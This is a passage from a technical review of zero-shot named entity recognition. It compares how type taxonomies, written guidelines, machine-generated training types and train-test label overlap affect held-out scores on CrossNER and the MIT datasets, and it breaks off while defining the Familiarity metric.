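The last two rows of the table complicate the comparison with other models. Yang and colleagues also renamed the types in the test datasets, and GPT-4 gained 7.1 points in English from the new names without any extra training. B2NER lost 7.4 points without the taxonomy. These numbers are close, so much of the taxonomy's benefit may come from clearer type names at test time, although the ablation doesn't separate this from its effect on training. The new names also contain information about the annotations, since someone who had seen only the label "location" would not have written "proximity or location description". InstructUIE scored 21.0 on MIT Restaurant without the new names, so part of B2NER's 36-point lead on that dataset comes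 from them.

### IEPile and confusable types

Gui and colleagues mostly kept the original labels and changed which types appear together in a prompt. Their training set, IEPile, combines 33 English and Chinese datasets into about two million instructions for extracting entities, relations and events.

Gui and colleagues were responding to two weaknesses of prompts that list a dataset's whole schema. One is that models trained on lists of one length can do worse on lists of another. When the researchers trained a model on full schemas and then asked for only ten types at a time, its scores dropped significantly, even though it had seen those types in training. It tended to return something for every type in the prompt. They therefore split each schema into small batches, aiming for six types per instruction for entities and four for relations and events. At test time, a schema of any size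 can be split the same way.

The other weakness is that a model rarely has to choose between similar types. Gui and colleagues call a type positive for a text if it occurs there and negative if it doesn't. For each type, they compiled a list of easily confused types, which they call hard negatives. For a text about layoffs, the prompt would also ask about dismissals, departures and a few unrelated types, all of which the model has to leave empty. This also saves training time. Covering a schema of 48 types in batches of four would take 12 instructions per text, but covering only the positives, hard negatives and a few others might take three.

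For entities, the hard negatives made little difference. Gui and colleagues suggest this is because entity types have clearer boundaries than relations or events, where the effect was larger. But they also found that their method did not stop the tuned model from confusing broad and narrow entity types. When a prompt contained both "person" and "scientist", the model tended to choose "person", because broad labels are common in the training data. CrossNER has many such pairs, and Yang and colleagues introduced "person->others" to handle this kind of overlap.

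IEPile's held-out results cover less than B2NER's because IEPile's training data includes MIT Movie and MIT Restaurant, which leaves only the five CrossNER domains of the seven-dataset test held out. The training data also includes MultiNERD, which, like CrossNER, consists of Wikipedia text. Gui and colleagues tuned four chat models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, which averaged between 55.6 and 57.9 on CrossNER, compared with 49.4 for InstructUIE and 58.5 for GPT-4. They also report scores before tuning for three of the models, which ranged from 34.8 to 50.1. The weakest gained most, and all ended up at about the same level, which suggests that the training data limited the scores more than the base models did. On two held-out Chinese datasets, the tuned models averaged 44.7 to 50.3 and GPT-4 averaged 39.0.

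On the same five CrossNER domains, B2NER-7B averages 72.3, at least 14 points above these IEPile models. The base models and test labels differ, so the gap can't be attributed to better training data alone.

### Reading the schema or covering more types

A higher held-out score could mean that a model has become better at using the schema in the prompt, or that its training covered more of the types in the test, under the same or different names.

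Coverage doesn't explain B2NER's lead over its own baseline very well, because both drew on the same datasets. B2NER-7B gained an average of 19 points on CrossNER, which has many familiar types, and 20 on the two MIT datasets, in which Yang and colleagues count every type as unseen. If familiar types were the main cause, the gain should have been largest on CrossNER. But by pruning to limit the common types, Yang and colleagues in effect widened the coverage without adding any data. The baseline saw the rare types too, but among hundreds of thousands of sentences about people and places, and may have learned little from them.

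A variant of B2NER-7B trained only on Chinese data gives better evidence that models read the labels. It averaged 61.3 on the English test, 11 points above the baseline, although none of its training labels were in English. The model must have connected the English labels with what it had learned from Chinese ones, presumably through its pretraining in both languages. But Chinese training labels can also cover the same meanings as English test labels. The Chinese data includes voice-assistant queries and video titles, which may be why this variant scored 68.5 on MIT Movie, slightly above the 67.6 of a variant trained only on English.

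Other results favour coverage, especially by closely related data. When Yang and colleagues trained on both languages instead of English alone, the English average rose from 64.6 to 69.8. In *Selecting and Merging*, Ding, Wei and Fan (2025) sorted more than 20 datasets into six domains, such as news, biomedicine and law, and trained a separate expert model on each domain. For each test dataset, they picked the three experts whose domains had the most similar text and the three that agreed best with the majority on ten unlabelled sentences. They merged the weights within each group of three and combined the two merged models' answers. This averaged 66.2 on the seven-dataset test, compared with 60.9 for a single model trained on all the data.

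Even the best single expert for each test dataset, trained on only part of the data, averaged 61.9, slightly more than one model trained on all of it. Going from three source domains to six raised the full method's score from 63.6 to 66.2, but nine gave 66.1. Ding and colleagues conclude that the result depends on how similar the source and target domains are, including how much their entity types overlap. Merging all six experts without any selection gave 64.3, several points more than training one model on everything, as one would expect if the datasets interfere with each other during joint training.

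Both explanations therefore seem to be partly right. The Chinese-only model shows that some of the ability doesn't depend on seeing the labels in training, while ACE 2004 shows how high a score can go when the training data includes a near copy of the test schema. Yang and colleagues did not separate the two effects, which they could have done by removing from B2NER's training data every type that resembles a test type, replacing it with an equal amount of other data, and measuring how far the score falls.

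### Later scores on the same test

Models have improved since 2024, but by less than some comparisons suggest. The table gives held-out scores. The average for the five CrossNER domains is calculated from the published results.

| Model | Year | CrossNER average | MIT Movie | MIT Restaurant | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructUIE | 2023 | 49.4 | 63.0 | 21.0 | 47.3 |
| B2NER-7B | 2024 | 72.3 | 70.2 | 56.8 | 69.8 |
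| B2NER-20B | 2024 | 75.3 | 71.4 | 57.1 | 72.1 |
| Ding and colleagues | 2025 | 67.7 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 66.2 |
| *Just Pass Twice*, 8B | 2026 | 75.5 | 76.5 | 64.4 | 74.1 |

*A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* (2025) reports an average score of 72.4 for an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. On CrossNER alone, *SAM-NER* (2026), a method that links specific entity types to more abstract ones, scored 66.3, lower than B2NER-7B.

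The baselines in these papers need checking. *Just Pass Twice* presents its score of 74.1 as 7.9 points above the previous best, the 66.2 from Ding and colleagues. It leaves out B2NER-20B, which scored only two points below 74.1. Ding and colleagues list B2NER at 64.6, and their B2NER figures for the seven datasets match those of the variant that Yang and colleagues trained only on English. *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* lists B2NER-7B at 59.7, which is 12.7 points below its own model and ten points below the score Yang and colleagues reported.

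The best model in the table has less than half as many parameters as B2NER-20B and leads it by only 0.2 points on CrossNER. Nearly all of its gain is on the MIT datasets, including 7.3 points on MIT Restaurant. It was trained on Wikipedia text annotated by another language model rather than by people, and its prompts defined what the restaurant annotators had counted as a location or a price. Even so, its score of 64.4 on MIT Restaurant is well below the 81.0 that BERT-base reached with labelled examples.

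## Do written definitions and guidelines help with a new schema?

Human annotators work from guidelines that define each type, settle borderline cases and give examples. Including those guidelines in the prompt should help a model by supplying details that the label alone lacks, provided the model uses them.

In 2023 there was some reason to doubt that written definitions would help. Sainz and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5 received definitions of the types and still scored only about 20 on the music and politics parts of CrossNER. They argue that what a model has already learned about a label can override a written definition, so a model needs training to follow guidelines. The prompt may also have contributed to the low scores, because *UniversalNER* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports 66.6 and 68.5 for the same model family on the same two datasets with label names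 alone.

### Types as Python classes

Sainz and colleagues built GoLLIE to test whether training solves the problem. They started from Code-LLaMA, a language model trained on program code, because their format puts every schema in Python. Here is one type from schema B in that format, applied to the invented sentence about Marta Ruiz. The guideline is in the docstring, the explanatory text inside the class, and the example mentions are in the comment:

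```python
@dataclass
class GeoPoliticalEntity(Entity):
    """A city, country or other place with a government.
    Do not use this type for mountains or rivers."""
    span: str  # Such as: "Paris", "Kenya"
```

text = "Marta Ruiz resigned from Orbin in May, and she has since moved to Lyon."
result = [
    GeoPoliticalEntity(span="Lyon")
]
```

GoLLIE writes everything after "result =", and running its answer as a program produces the extracted records. A user can add a type by writing another class. On every held-out dataset, fewer than 1% of GoLLIE's outputs were unreadable or used a class not defined in the prompt.

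To stop the model from simply recognising each dataset by its list of classes, Sainz and colleagues added five kinds of noise to the training prompts:

1. They shuffled the order of the classes.
2. They deleted some classes at random from both the prompt and the answer, so that the model would learn to extract only what the prompt defines.
3. They used a chat model to paraphrase the definitions.
4. They drew five example mentions for each prompt from a pool of ten per type.
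5. They replaced some class names with placeholders such as "LABEL_1", which left only the definition and the examples to go on.

Sainz and colleagues also updated only a small set of added weights, about 0.5% of the total. In an early experiment with LLaMA-2, updating all the weights led to a score of 16.7 on the held-out MIT Movie dataset after three passes over the training data, compared with 44.2 for the lighter method. Both versions had guidelines in their prompts. The researchers suspect the fully trained model had memorised its training data, though they did not search for the best settings for it.

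Sainz and colleagues trained GoLLIE mostly on news and biomedical text, then tested it on 17 held-out test sets. These covered entities and events in tweets, search queries, reports of cybercrime, manufacturing papers and other text. Their baseline used the same language model and training datasets, but its prompts contained only the class names.

With guidelines, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 55.3 across the 17 test sets, compared with 42.3 for the baseline. On the seven-dataset test alone, the averages were 58.4 and 39.7. On the test portions of the training datasets, guidelines made no difference (73.0 against 73.3), because the baseline had learned those rules from thousands of labelled examples. They also didn't help on E3C, a held-out medical dataset whose schema closely resembles one in the training data. Guidelines seem to provide roughly the same information as labelled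 examples, so they matter when no such examples are available.

### Definitions, examples and noise

Sainz and colleagues removed the parts of their method one at a time:

| Version of GoLLIE | Average F1 on held-out test sets |
|---|---|
| Full method | 55.3 |
| without shuffled classes | 55.9 |
| without paraphrased definitions | 54.8 |
| without masked class names | 54.6 |
| without deleted classes | 54.0 |
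| without example mentions | 49.9 |
| without guidelines or noise (baseline) | 42.3 |

The noise added during training had surprisingly little effect. Shuffling, paraphrasing and masking made no statistically significant difference, and deleting classes raised the score by 1.3 points. Masking the class names was supposed to force the model to use the definitions, but a model trained with the names always visible did almost as well.

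Removing the example mentions lowered the score by 5.4 points, far more than removing any kind of noise did. Without the mentions, the model still scored 7.6 points above the baseline. Most of that gain probably came from the definitions, since the noise contributed so little, but no row of the table removes only the definitions.

A later experiment by Wang, Xiao and colleagues, who built the extractor CALON, comes closer to isolating the effect of definitions. They ran GoLLIE on 15 entity datasets with short descriptions but no example mentions in the docstrings, then again with empty docstrings. GoLLIE averaged 44.3 with descriptions and 34.8 without, although its scores on familiar test sets were generally lower than in the original GoLLIE paper. The 9.5-point gain may overstate how much definitions help, because GoLLIE had always seen docstrings in training and empty ones were unfamiliar.

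### Scores on seen and unseen types

Sainz and colleagues also scored the types that resemble a training type separately from the rest:

| Model | Seen types | Unseen types | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 7B | 41.2 | 31.6 | 9.6 |
| GoLLIE, 7B | 54.6 | 47.5 | 7.1 |
| GoLLIE, 13B | 54.2 | 48.0 | 6.2 |
| GoLLIE, 34B | 54.7 | 51.4 | 3.3 |

Guidelines raised the 7B model's score by 13.4 points on seen types and 15.9 on unseen ones. They helped almost as much on seen types because a familiar type name can cover different things in a new dataset, and a guideline can explain what it covers. Larger models improved only on unseen types, perhaps because they know more about unusual subjects or follow instructions better.

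The results behind the averages vary considerably. In six of the seven datasets of the usual test, GoLLIE scored higher on unseen types than on seen ones. In CrossNER AI, for example, the baseline scored 43.5 on seen types and 21.1 on unseen ones, while GoLLIE scored 57.8 and 60.0. The remaining gap comes from a few datasets, including CrossNER politics (64.0 and 31.9) and WikiEvents, where GoLLIE identified none of the unseen entity types correctly. Unseen types are therefore not always difficult. Song titles are fairly easy to recognise once the prompt includes that type, whereas "miscellaneous" is hard even for a model trained on a type with that name.

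### What guidelines fixed and what they didn't

The scores for individual types differ even more. The table shows some of the cases that Sainz and colleagues examined, with the guidelines shortened.

| Dataset | Type | Guideline | F1 without | F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Movie | trailer | a short promotional video or preview of a film | 0.0 | 76.4 |
| CrossNER AI | task | a research problem within a field of AI | 2.7 | 63.9 |
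| CrossNER literature | writer | a person who creates literary works | 4.2 | 65.1 |
| CrossNER politics | political party | an organisation that competes in a country's elections | 11.2 | 34.9 |
| CrossNER science | scientist | a person who studies a natural science or is an expert in one | 2.1 | 5.8 |
| CrossNER AI | miscellaneous | named entities that fit no other type | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| MultiNERD | time | well-defined periods, such as eras, centuries and years | 1.4 | 3.5 |

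"Trailer" and "task" each have several meanings, and a short definition was enough to show which one the annotators meant. The guideline for "miscellaneous" gives no positive description of what to find.

GoLLIE labelled years as "time", following the guideline for that label, but MultiNERD's annotators had not marked them. No model can both follow such a guideline and score well. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes published guidelines as often incomplete, and tests whether a language model annotates better after a round of guideline corrections that needs little human supervision.

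GoLLIE's errors on scientists and political parties are harder to explain, because the definitions of both are clear. It usually labelled scientists as persons, even though the guideline for "person" in that schema excludes them, and often labelled political parties as organisations. Sainz and colleagues attribute the second error to the training data, where parties are common and always labelled as organisations. That can't be the whole explanation, since writers are presumably labelled as persons in the training data, yet GoLLIE distinguished them from other persons in the literature schema.

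The base model seems to be part of the reason. *GUIDEX* (De La Fuente, Sainz and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1, a newer 8-billion-parameter model, on the same human-annotated datasets and in the same code format as GoLLIE. It scored 38.4 on scientists and 58.6 on political parties, far above GoLLIE but still well below its own scores on plain types such as "country". So some failures in 2023 that looked like a limit of written guidelines were partly due to the model used.

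### Information from the target dataset

GoLLIE's results count as zero-shot in the usual sense, because the model was not trained on any labelled examples from the test datasets, but labelled examples from some of those datasets did shape the prompts. When a dataset had no published guidelines, Sainz and colleagues had human experts write them from the annotations in its development split. When the guidelines contained no example mentions, the researchers either compiled some by hand or sampled frequent ones from the dataset's training split.

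The CrossNER AI prompt appears to contain traces of this. Its example mentions for "programming language" include "C + +", with the spaces often found in tokenized datasets. Somebody writing the list from general knowledge would have typed "C++".

This matters because example mentions are the most valuable single component in the ablation. They show where spans begin and end and what kind of phrase qualifies, but unlike the full labelled sentences in a few-shot prompt, they don't show the context or what the annotators left unmarked. An expert who has read the development split can also write the annotators' habits into the definition. The baseline received none of this, so part of the 13-point gain comes from extra information about the target, and the rest comes from the model's ability to use a definition that somebody could have written in advance. Sainz and colleagues don't report separate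 averages for the datasets with published guidelines and those without, so the size of each part is unknown.

A customer with a new schema can usually write a definition and name a few examples, so it is reasonable to give a model this information, as long as it is clear that the model received it. A score obtained this way is weak evidence of how the model would do if the customer had no annotated data to consult.

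### Definitions written by ChatGPT

Writing guidelines by hand takes time, especially for a training set with hundreds of types. Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues (2024), in *Show Less, Instruct More*, had ChatGPT write them for their model SLIMER. Each type has a one-sentence definition followed by a few guidelines, mostly warnings about ambiguous words and things to leave out. SLIMER's prompt is in plain English and covers one type at a time, so the model must process a text 12 times to cover the 12 types in MIT Movie.

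Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues wanted a test in which most types were new. They began with the roughly 13,000 types in Pile-NER and kept only those with at least 100 instances. They merged spelling variants and removed types that also occur in the test datasets, except for common ones such as "person" and "location". For each of the 391 remaining types, they took five texts that contained it and five that didn't. This made 3,910 training examples, compared with about 165,000 for GoLLIE. Only 4 of the 55 different type names they counted in the seven-dataset test also occurred in training.

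SLIMER averaged 54.0 on that test, and a version without definitions and guidelines averaged 51.3. Another test used BUSTER, a dataset of financial documents with types such as "buying company" and "selling company". None of the compared models had been trained on any of these types. SLIMER scored 45.3 with definitions and 40.4 without. Results without definitions varied by about five points across only three training runs, so the evidence for the gain on BUSTER is weak. With definitions, the variation fell to about one point.

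These definitions also contain information from the target datasets, because ChatGPT wrote each one using three examples of the type, sampled at random from the dataset in question. For example, the guideline for "price" in MIT Restaurant includes an instruction to label words like "cheap" and "inexpensive", and F1 for that type rose by 12.6 points. The guideline for "person" in the politics data excludes politicians, a peculiarity of CrossNER, and it raised F1 by 17.6 points. Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues acknowledge that three examples may not be available for a new type, but argue that finding them is easier than writing full guidelines.

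Generated guidelines can also lower scores. SLIMER's score for "product" in CrossNER AI fell from 20.4 to 6.0, and its scores for "award" in the music data and "amenity" in MIT Restaurant each fell by about five points. Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues suggest that some guidelines were too strict, so the model made fewer false predictions but missed more entities. The "amenity" guideline also contradicts itself by warning against abstract qualities such as "ambiance" but giving "steampunk flavored" as an example.

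The same guidelines can produce very different results in a different format. Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues retrained GoLLIE's method with SLIMER's base model, types and guidelines. The two methods performed almost equally on the seven-dataset test (53.2 for GoLLIE and 54.0 for SLIMER), but on BUSTER GoLLIE's method scored 15.2 and SLIMER 45.3. The change of base model explains little of this gap, because GoLLIE's method scored about as low on BUSTER with its original base model (14.5). Zamai and colleagues had speculated that the original model, built for code, was unfamiliar with financial text and long definitions. A more likely cause is that GoLLIE has to process the guidelines for several types at once while handling documents much longer than the passages in its training data, but no experiment tested this.

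### Definitions and new types in Italian

The three-tier test of SLIMER-IT, the Italian version, provides better evidence that definitions help with new types in particular, because the model trains on only three types. Zamai, Rigutini and colleagues compared versions with and without definitions on five base models:

| Base model | Effect of definitions on news, trained types | Unseen types, without definitions | Unseen types, with definitions |
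|---|---|---|---|
| Camoscio | −0.3 | 32.3 | 38.7 |
| LLaMA-2 | +2.6 | 32.4 | 35.2 |
| Mistral | +2.8 | 35.6 | 40.6 |
| LLaMA-3 | −0.6 | 27.6 | 50.7 |
| LLaMAntino-3 | +1.7 | 30.9 | 54.7 |

Definitions changed scores on trained types by less than three points. They always raised scores on unseen types, by 2.8 to 23.8 points. In the other domains, where familiar types appeared in unfamiliar texts, the effect ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 8.4.

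The two LLaMA-3 family models were the weakest of the five on unseen types without definitions, but the strongest by at least ten points with them. Their advantage therefore came from using the definitions better, rather than from already knowing what labels like "celestial body" meant. This fits Llama 3.1's improvement on scientists and political parties, and suggests that results from 2023 underestimate how much guidelines can help a recent model. But ChatGPT wrote these definitions the same way as for SLIMER, so information from the test data may again account for some of the gains on unseen types.

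### Generating the whole schema

De La Fuente and colleagues generated the schemas and annotated data as well as the guidelines. Their method, GuideX, uses the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to summarise each document's main points, organise them into a structured record, write Python classes with detailed docstrings to fit that record, and extract the matching passages as instances of those classes. Running the result as code exposes undefined types and other errors, and a script discards the faulty annotations. GuideX produced a dataset with 28,677 different labels from about 10,000 educational web pages.

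De La Fuente and colleagues then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on different combinations of data and tested it on the usual seven datasets:

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 30.1 |
| GuideX | 37.1 |
| Human annotations | 62.8 |
| GuideX, then human annotations | 64.2 |

GuideX alone added seven points, although the score on MIT Movie fell from 40.9 to 31.6. Human-annotated data added more than 30 points, even though it contains far fewer types. One reason may be that GuideX consists of whole documents, while the tests and most of the human-annotated data consist of sentences. Training on GuideX before the human-annotated data raised the average by 1.4 points, which is close to the variation between training runs.

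The gains were much larger for some of the types that GoLLIE had confused. Scores rose from 38.4 to 51.2 for scientists, from 35.1 to 44.4 for politicians and from 58.6 to 65.3 for political parties. Scores for locations and countries hardly changed, and those for miscellaneous entities fell by two to three points.

De La Fuente and colleagues credit the guidelines with teaching the model to tell narrow types from broad ones. Their experiments can't separate this effect from exposure to more types, because they didn't train a model on the GuideX data without its docstrings. The generated labels include over 90% of the type names in CrossNER. The two largest gains over human annotations alone were in CrossNER science (4.5 points) and politics (3.3 points), both in the group of domains whose labels GuideX covers well. This conflicts with their statement that models gained most in domains whose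 labels are missing from GuideX or only partly covered. The gains on scientists and politicians could therefore come largely from practice on similar labels.

### When the name is enough

A definition can help only if it contains something the model couldn't have worked out from the name. How much it adds depends on the model's training and the wording of the label. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested CALON, GoLLIE and GLiNER2 (another small extractor that reads the schema alongside the text) with and without type descriptions. The table gives each model's average entity F1 with descriptions and, in brackets, the difference from its score with names alone.

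| Entity datasets | CALON | GLiNER2 | GoLLIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNER | 67.8 (+1.6) | 62.4 (+3.7) | 52.7 (+7.7) |
| MIT Movie and Restaurant | 62.3 (+1.0) | 53.0 (+8.0) | 38.2 (+5.1) |
| Scientific, biomedical and unusual texts | 56.6 (+2.9) | 41.1 (+8.2) | 36.3 (+17.1) |
| Personal information | 58.5 (+1.3) | 50.2 (−1.1) | 47.5 (+2.8) |

Descriptions improved CALON's scores by only one to three points. Its training data includes every entity type name in these tests, so it had already learned roughly what each name means. Its developers also left out each description 30% of the time in training, so it learned to work without them. GoLLIE was trained on few entity types and depended on descriptions much more. On SciER, a dataset of scientific papers whose three types cover datasets, methods and tasks, descriptions raised GoLLIE's score from 17.6 to 54.6 and CALON's from 67.8 to 70.9.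 Type names like "method" are vague, but a model trained on thousands of labelled methods doesn't need a description to apply them.

Relations show a different pattern from entity types. On CrossRE, a relation dataset covering news and the five CrossNER subjects, descriptions taken from the definitions in the dataset's paper raised CALON's average from 29.1 to 45.4 when it received the correct entities. Wang, Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to relation names, which often leave the meaning unclear. The label "role", for example, is much easier to misunderstand than an entity label like "university". It could describe an actor and a film, or an employee and a company, and it doesn't show which of the two comes first.

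Longer prompts don't always help, though. Descriptions lowered CALON's average on another group of eight relation tests from 40.9 to 36.4. On one of these, which only requires linking a pronoun to the right person's name, its score fell from 84.6 to 76.3. GLiNER2's average fell from 36.8 with names alone to 4.9 with descriptions on four datasets of laptop and restaurant reviews, in which the relation between an opinion and its subject is the sentiment. Wang, Xiao and colleagues don't examine why the scores fell.

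The clearest failure is a variant of UniversalNER trained on descriptions of entity types instead of their names. Zhou and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe each entity's type in a short sentence, which produced about 353,000 different descriptions. The variant averaged 11.8 points less than the version trained on names. The researchers suggest this is because the test datasets all use words or short phrases as labels, while the variant had trained on sentences. In one example they give, though, the variant responded more consistently than the other version when they reworded the name of a type.

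This result is weak evidence about the effect of adding a definition to a name, because the variant replaced the names with descriptions. As Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues note, ChatGPT also described the same type differently from one text to the next, so the model never learned a stable meaning for it. The tagger in *Just Pass Twice* keeps the names. It reads each definition next to the name in the prompt and also turns the definition into a vector.

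## Do thousands of machine-made types teach transfer or cover the test?

Besides defining individual types in writing, researchers can prepare a model for new schemas by training it on far more types than any human-annotated dataset contains. OntoNotes has 18 types, and the merged taxonomy behind B2NER has a little over 400. A language model can annotate text with thousands, and extractors trained on such data do well on held-out datasets. This may be because they have learned to interpret type names in general, or because their training types include most of those in the test.

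### Pile-NER and its long tail

Zhou and colleagues made the best-known dataset of this kind, Pile-NER, to train UniversalNER. They took the Pile, a large English corpus assembled from 22 smaller ones, cut its documents into passages of at most 256 tokens, and sampled 50,000 of them. They prompted ChatGPT (a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5) to extract all the entities in each passage and name their types. The prompt contained no list of types, so the type names came from ChatGPT. They discarded unreadable outputs, non-English entities and empty categories such as "misc", which left 45,889 passages with 240,725 entities of 13,020 types.

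Most of these types hardly ever occur. The table follows Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by frequency, and the type counts and averages are calculated from that breakdown.

| Types, by frequency | Number of types | Share of all mentions | Mentions per type | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 130 | 74% | 1,370 | person, organization, technology |
| Next 9% | 1,172 | 19% | 39 | county, cell, equipment |
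| Remaining 90% | 11,718 | 7% | 1.4 | pokemon, immune response, input device |

When Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues selected training data for SLIMER from Pile-NER, they found only 455 types with at least 100 instances. A model trained on Pile-NER therefore trains on many examples of a few hundred types, about as many types as B2NER's taxonomy contains, and on only one or two examples of thousands of others.

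### Questions with an empty answer

UniversalNER handles one entity type at a time. Each training prompt contains a passage and a question about what describes a given type in the text, and the model answers with a list of entities. ChatGPT's annotations include only types that occur in the passage, so every question built from them has at least one entity in its answer. A model trained on these questions alone never learns to return an empty list.

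That is a serious problem in a test because a query in MIT Movie contains about two entities on average, but the schema has 12 types. If a model finds both entities in a query but also returns one wrong phrase for each of the ten other types, its recall is 1, its precision is 2/12, and its F1 is 0.29.

Zhou and colleagues therefore added questions about absent types, with an empty list as the correct answer. They tried two ways of choosing these types and measured the average F1 of the 7-billion-parameter model on the seven-dataset test:

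| Questions about absent types | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 31.5 |
| Every type equally likely | 47.7 |
| Types drawn in proportion to their frequency | 53.4 |

The long tail of rare types probably explains why drawing absent types by frequency works better than drawing them uniformly. With uniform drawing, nine in ten of the absent types occur only once or twice in the whole dataset. A common type like "person" then nearly always has an answer in training and a rare type usually has none, so the model can guess from the name whether there is an answer without reading the passage. With drawing by frequency, training also includes many passages where "person" has no answer.

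All three models trained on the same passages and entity annotations, so almost 22 points of held-out F1 came from learning when to return nothing. That gain has little to do with how many types the data contains or how many of them appear in the test.

### What UniversalNER scored

Zhou and colleagues also trained versions with human annotations from the datasets in their 43-dataset collection, excluding CrossNER and the two MIT datasets. Their text gives the best average as 60.0, but their table gives 61.8. This report uses 61.8 because it matches the average of the seven scores in the table.

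| Model | CrossNER average | MIT Movie | MIT Restaurant | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 58.9 | 5.3 | 32.8 | 47.5 |
| UniversalNER, 7B | 60.0 | 42.4 | 31.7 | 53.4 |
| UniversalNER, 13B | 60.9 | 48.7 | 36.2 | 55.6 |
| 7B, human annotations only | 66.0 | 54.2 | 16.0 | 57.2 |
| 7B, Pile-NER, then human annotations | 67.2 | 61.2 | 35.2 | 61.8 |

UniversalNER beat ChatGPT, the model that had annotated its training data. Nearly all of the lead on this test comes from MIT Movie, where ChatGPT scored only 5.3, probably more because of a badly suited prompt than a lack of ability. (In the GuideX experiments, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 40.9 on the same dataset without any extraction training.) The two models are almost level on CrossNER. The lead is broader on the full collection of 43 datasets, where UniversalNER-7B averaged 41.7 to ChatGPT's 34.9 and was ahead in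 all nine domains.

The last two rows show how much the machine-made types add to human annotations. They raised the CrossNER average by only 1.2 points, but MIT Movie by 7.0 and MIT Restaurant by 19.2. This could be because Pile-NER mainly supplied types that the human-annotated datasets lack, or because practice on a wide variety of types helped most where the schema is unusual. B2NER gained only 0.3 points from Pile-NER, perhaps because its developers had already balanced their human annotations across types.

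### Nearly every test type has its name in Pile-NER

Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues counted 55 different type names in the seven-dataset test and compared them with the type names in several models' training data. Pile-NER contains 52 of the 55, or 95%. It includes every type name in five of the datasets, 10 of 12 in MIT Movie, and 10 of 11 in CrossNER literature.

This overlap can arise without anyone looking at the test, because test schemas consist largely of ordinary nouns such as "song" and "university", and a language model that is free to name types will use the same nouns. The labels that GuideX generated also overlapped with the test labels in this way.

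| Model | Share of test type names seen in training | Average F1 on the seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| UniversalNER, 7B | 95% | 53.4 |
| GLiNER | 95% | 60.9 |
| GNER, 7B | 95% | 66.1 |
| GoLLIE, 7B | 22% | 58.4 |
| SLIMER, 7B | 7% | 54.0 |

GLiNER, a small model that matches spans of text with type names, and GNER were both trained on Pile-NER. The share of test type names seen in training doesn't predict how the models rank. GoLLIE beat UniversalNER with less than a quarter as many familiar names, though its prompts contained definitions and example mentions. GNER beat UniversalNER by almost 13 points with the same training passages. Training method clearly matters a great deal, so comparing finished models is a poor way to measure the effect of overlap.

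Zamai, Zugarini and colleagues also retrained GNER on SLIMER's data, from which they had removed nearly all the test types. Its average fell from 66.1 to 48.2, and on BUSTER, where every type is new, it scored 14.4. This suggests that the original average depended heavily on overlap with the test types. But the retrained model also had a different base model and only 3,910 training examples, so it's unclear how much of the 18-point loss came from removing the test types.

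In 2026, *SAM-NER* still trained on Pile-NER, along with the entity part of IEPile, and reported its CrossNER results as zero-shot.

### One architecture, five synthetic datasets

A fairer comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the data. *FAMILIARITY* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2024) trained GLiNER models on five synthetic datasets, three models per dataset, and tested them on the usual seven evaluation datasets. It used the original GLiNER settings and trained every model for 60,000 steps of eight examples each, so that larger datasets wouldn't benefit from longer training. The AskNews model was an exception because its training continued from the NuNER model, following its developers' approach.

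| Training data | Source of the annotations | Sentences or passages | Types | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERetrieve | a knowledge base | 3,437,600 | 500 | 28.7 |
| LitSet | a knowledge base | 972,600 | 242,900 | 38.0 |
| NuNER | GPT-3.5 | 971,800 | 192,100 | 55.1 |
| Pile-NER | GPT-3.5 | 45,900 | 12,600 | 56.8 |
| AskNews | news articles, added to NuNER | 49,400 | 12,600 | 58.5 |

NERetrieve has more text than the other four training datasets combined, but it produced the worst model. It also has by far the fewest types and lacks many of the test types. The other four each contain more than 80% of the test types, and in some cases all of them. Golde and colleagues conclude that none of the seven test datasets is a true zero-shot test for models trained on this kind of data.

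Training on the test's type names doesn't guarantee a high score. LitSet overlaps with the test about as much as Pile-NER does, but the model trained on it scored almost 19 points lower. LitSet's annotations come from a dataset for entity linking, which means connecting names in a text to entries in a knowledge base. That dataset leaves many entities unmarked, with fewer than one marked mention per sentence on average. A model trained on these annotations may learn the type names but also learn to skip many of the entities it should extract.

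Golde and colleagues then compared each model's F1 on individual test types whose names occur in its training data with its F1 on types whose names don't. The types seen in training scored higher with all five datasets, except that with LitSet, types with fewer than 100 training mentions scored lower than unseen ones.

Among the familiar types, F1 also rose with the number of mentions in training. Golde and colleagues fitted a line of the form

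$$F_1 = a + b \log_{10} n$$

where *n* is the number of times the type occurs in the training data. The slope *b* was between 0.04 and 0.08, depending on the dataset. Each tenfold increase in mentions therefore went with a gain of 4 to 8 points, so a type with 10,000 mentions would score 8 to 16 points higher than one with 100. The gains did not stop at any particular number of mentions, though each further gain takes ten times as much data.

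These correlations compare types that differ in difficulty. "Person" is frequent in any synthetic dataset, but it is also easy, since nearly every pretrained model recognises people's names. Some of the slope would probably remain even if frequency had no effect on learning. For datasets like Pile-NER, the group of unseen types may also be too small for a reliable comparison. If 52 of the 55 type names occur in training, only three types are unseen, and one unusual type can shift their average a lot.

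### The Familiarity metric

Counting exact matches also misses types with different names but similar meanings. A model trained on "corporation" has practiced finding companies, even if the type "company" never occurred in training. Golde and colleagues therefore devised a metric, Familiarity, that measures how close in meaning the training types are to each test type and how often they occur. It runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means a small label shift, their term for the difference between the training and test types.

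The calculation for a test type *t* has four steps.

1. An embedding model turns each type name into a vector, so that names with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. For every training type *j*, take the cosine similarity between its vector and that of *t*, and replace negative values with 0. This is the clipped similarity:
$$s_j = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\mathbf{v}_t, \mathbf{v}_j)\bigr)$$
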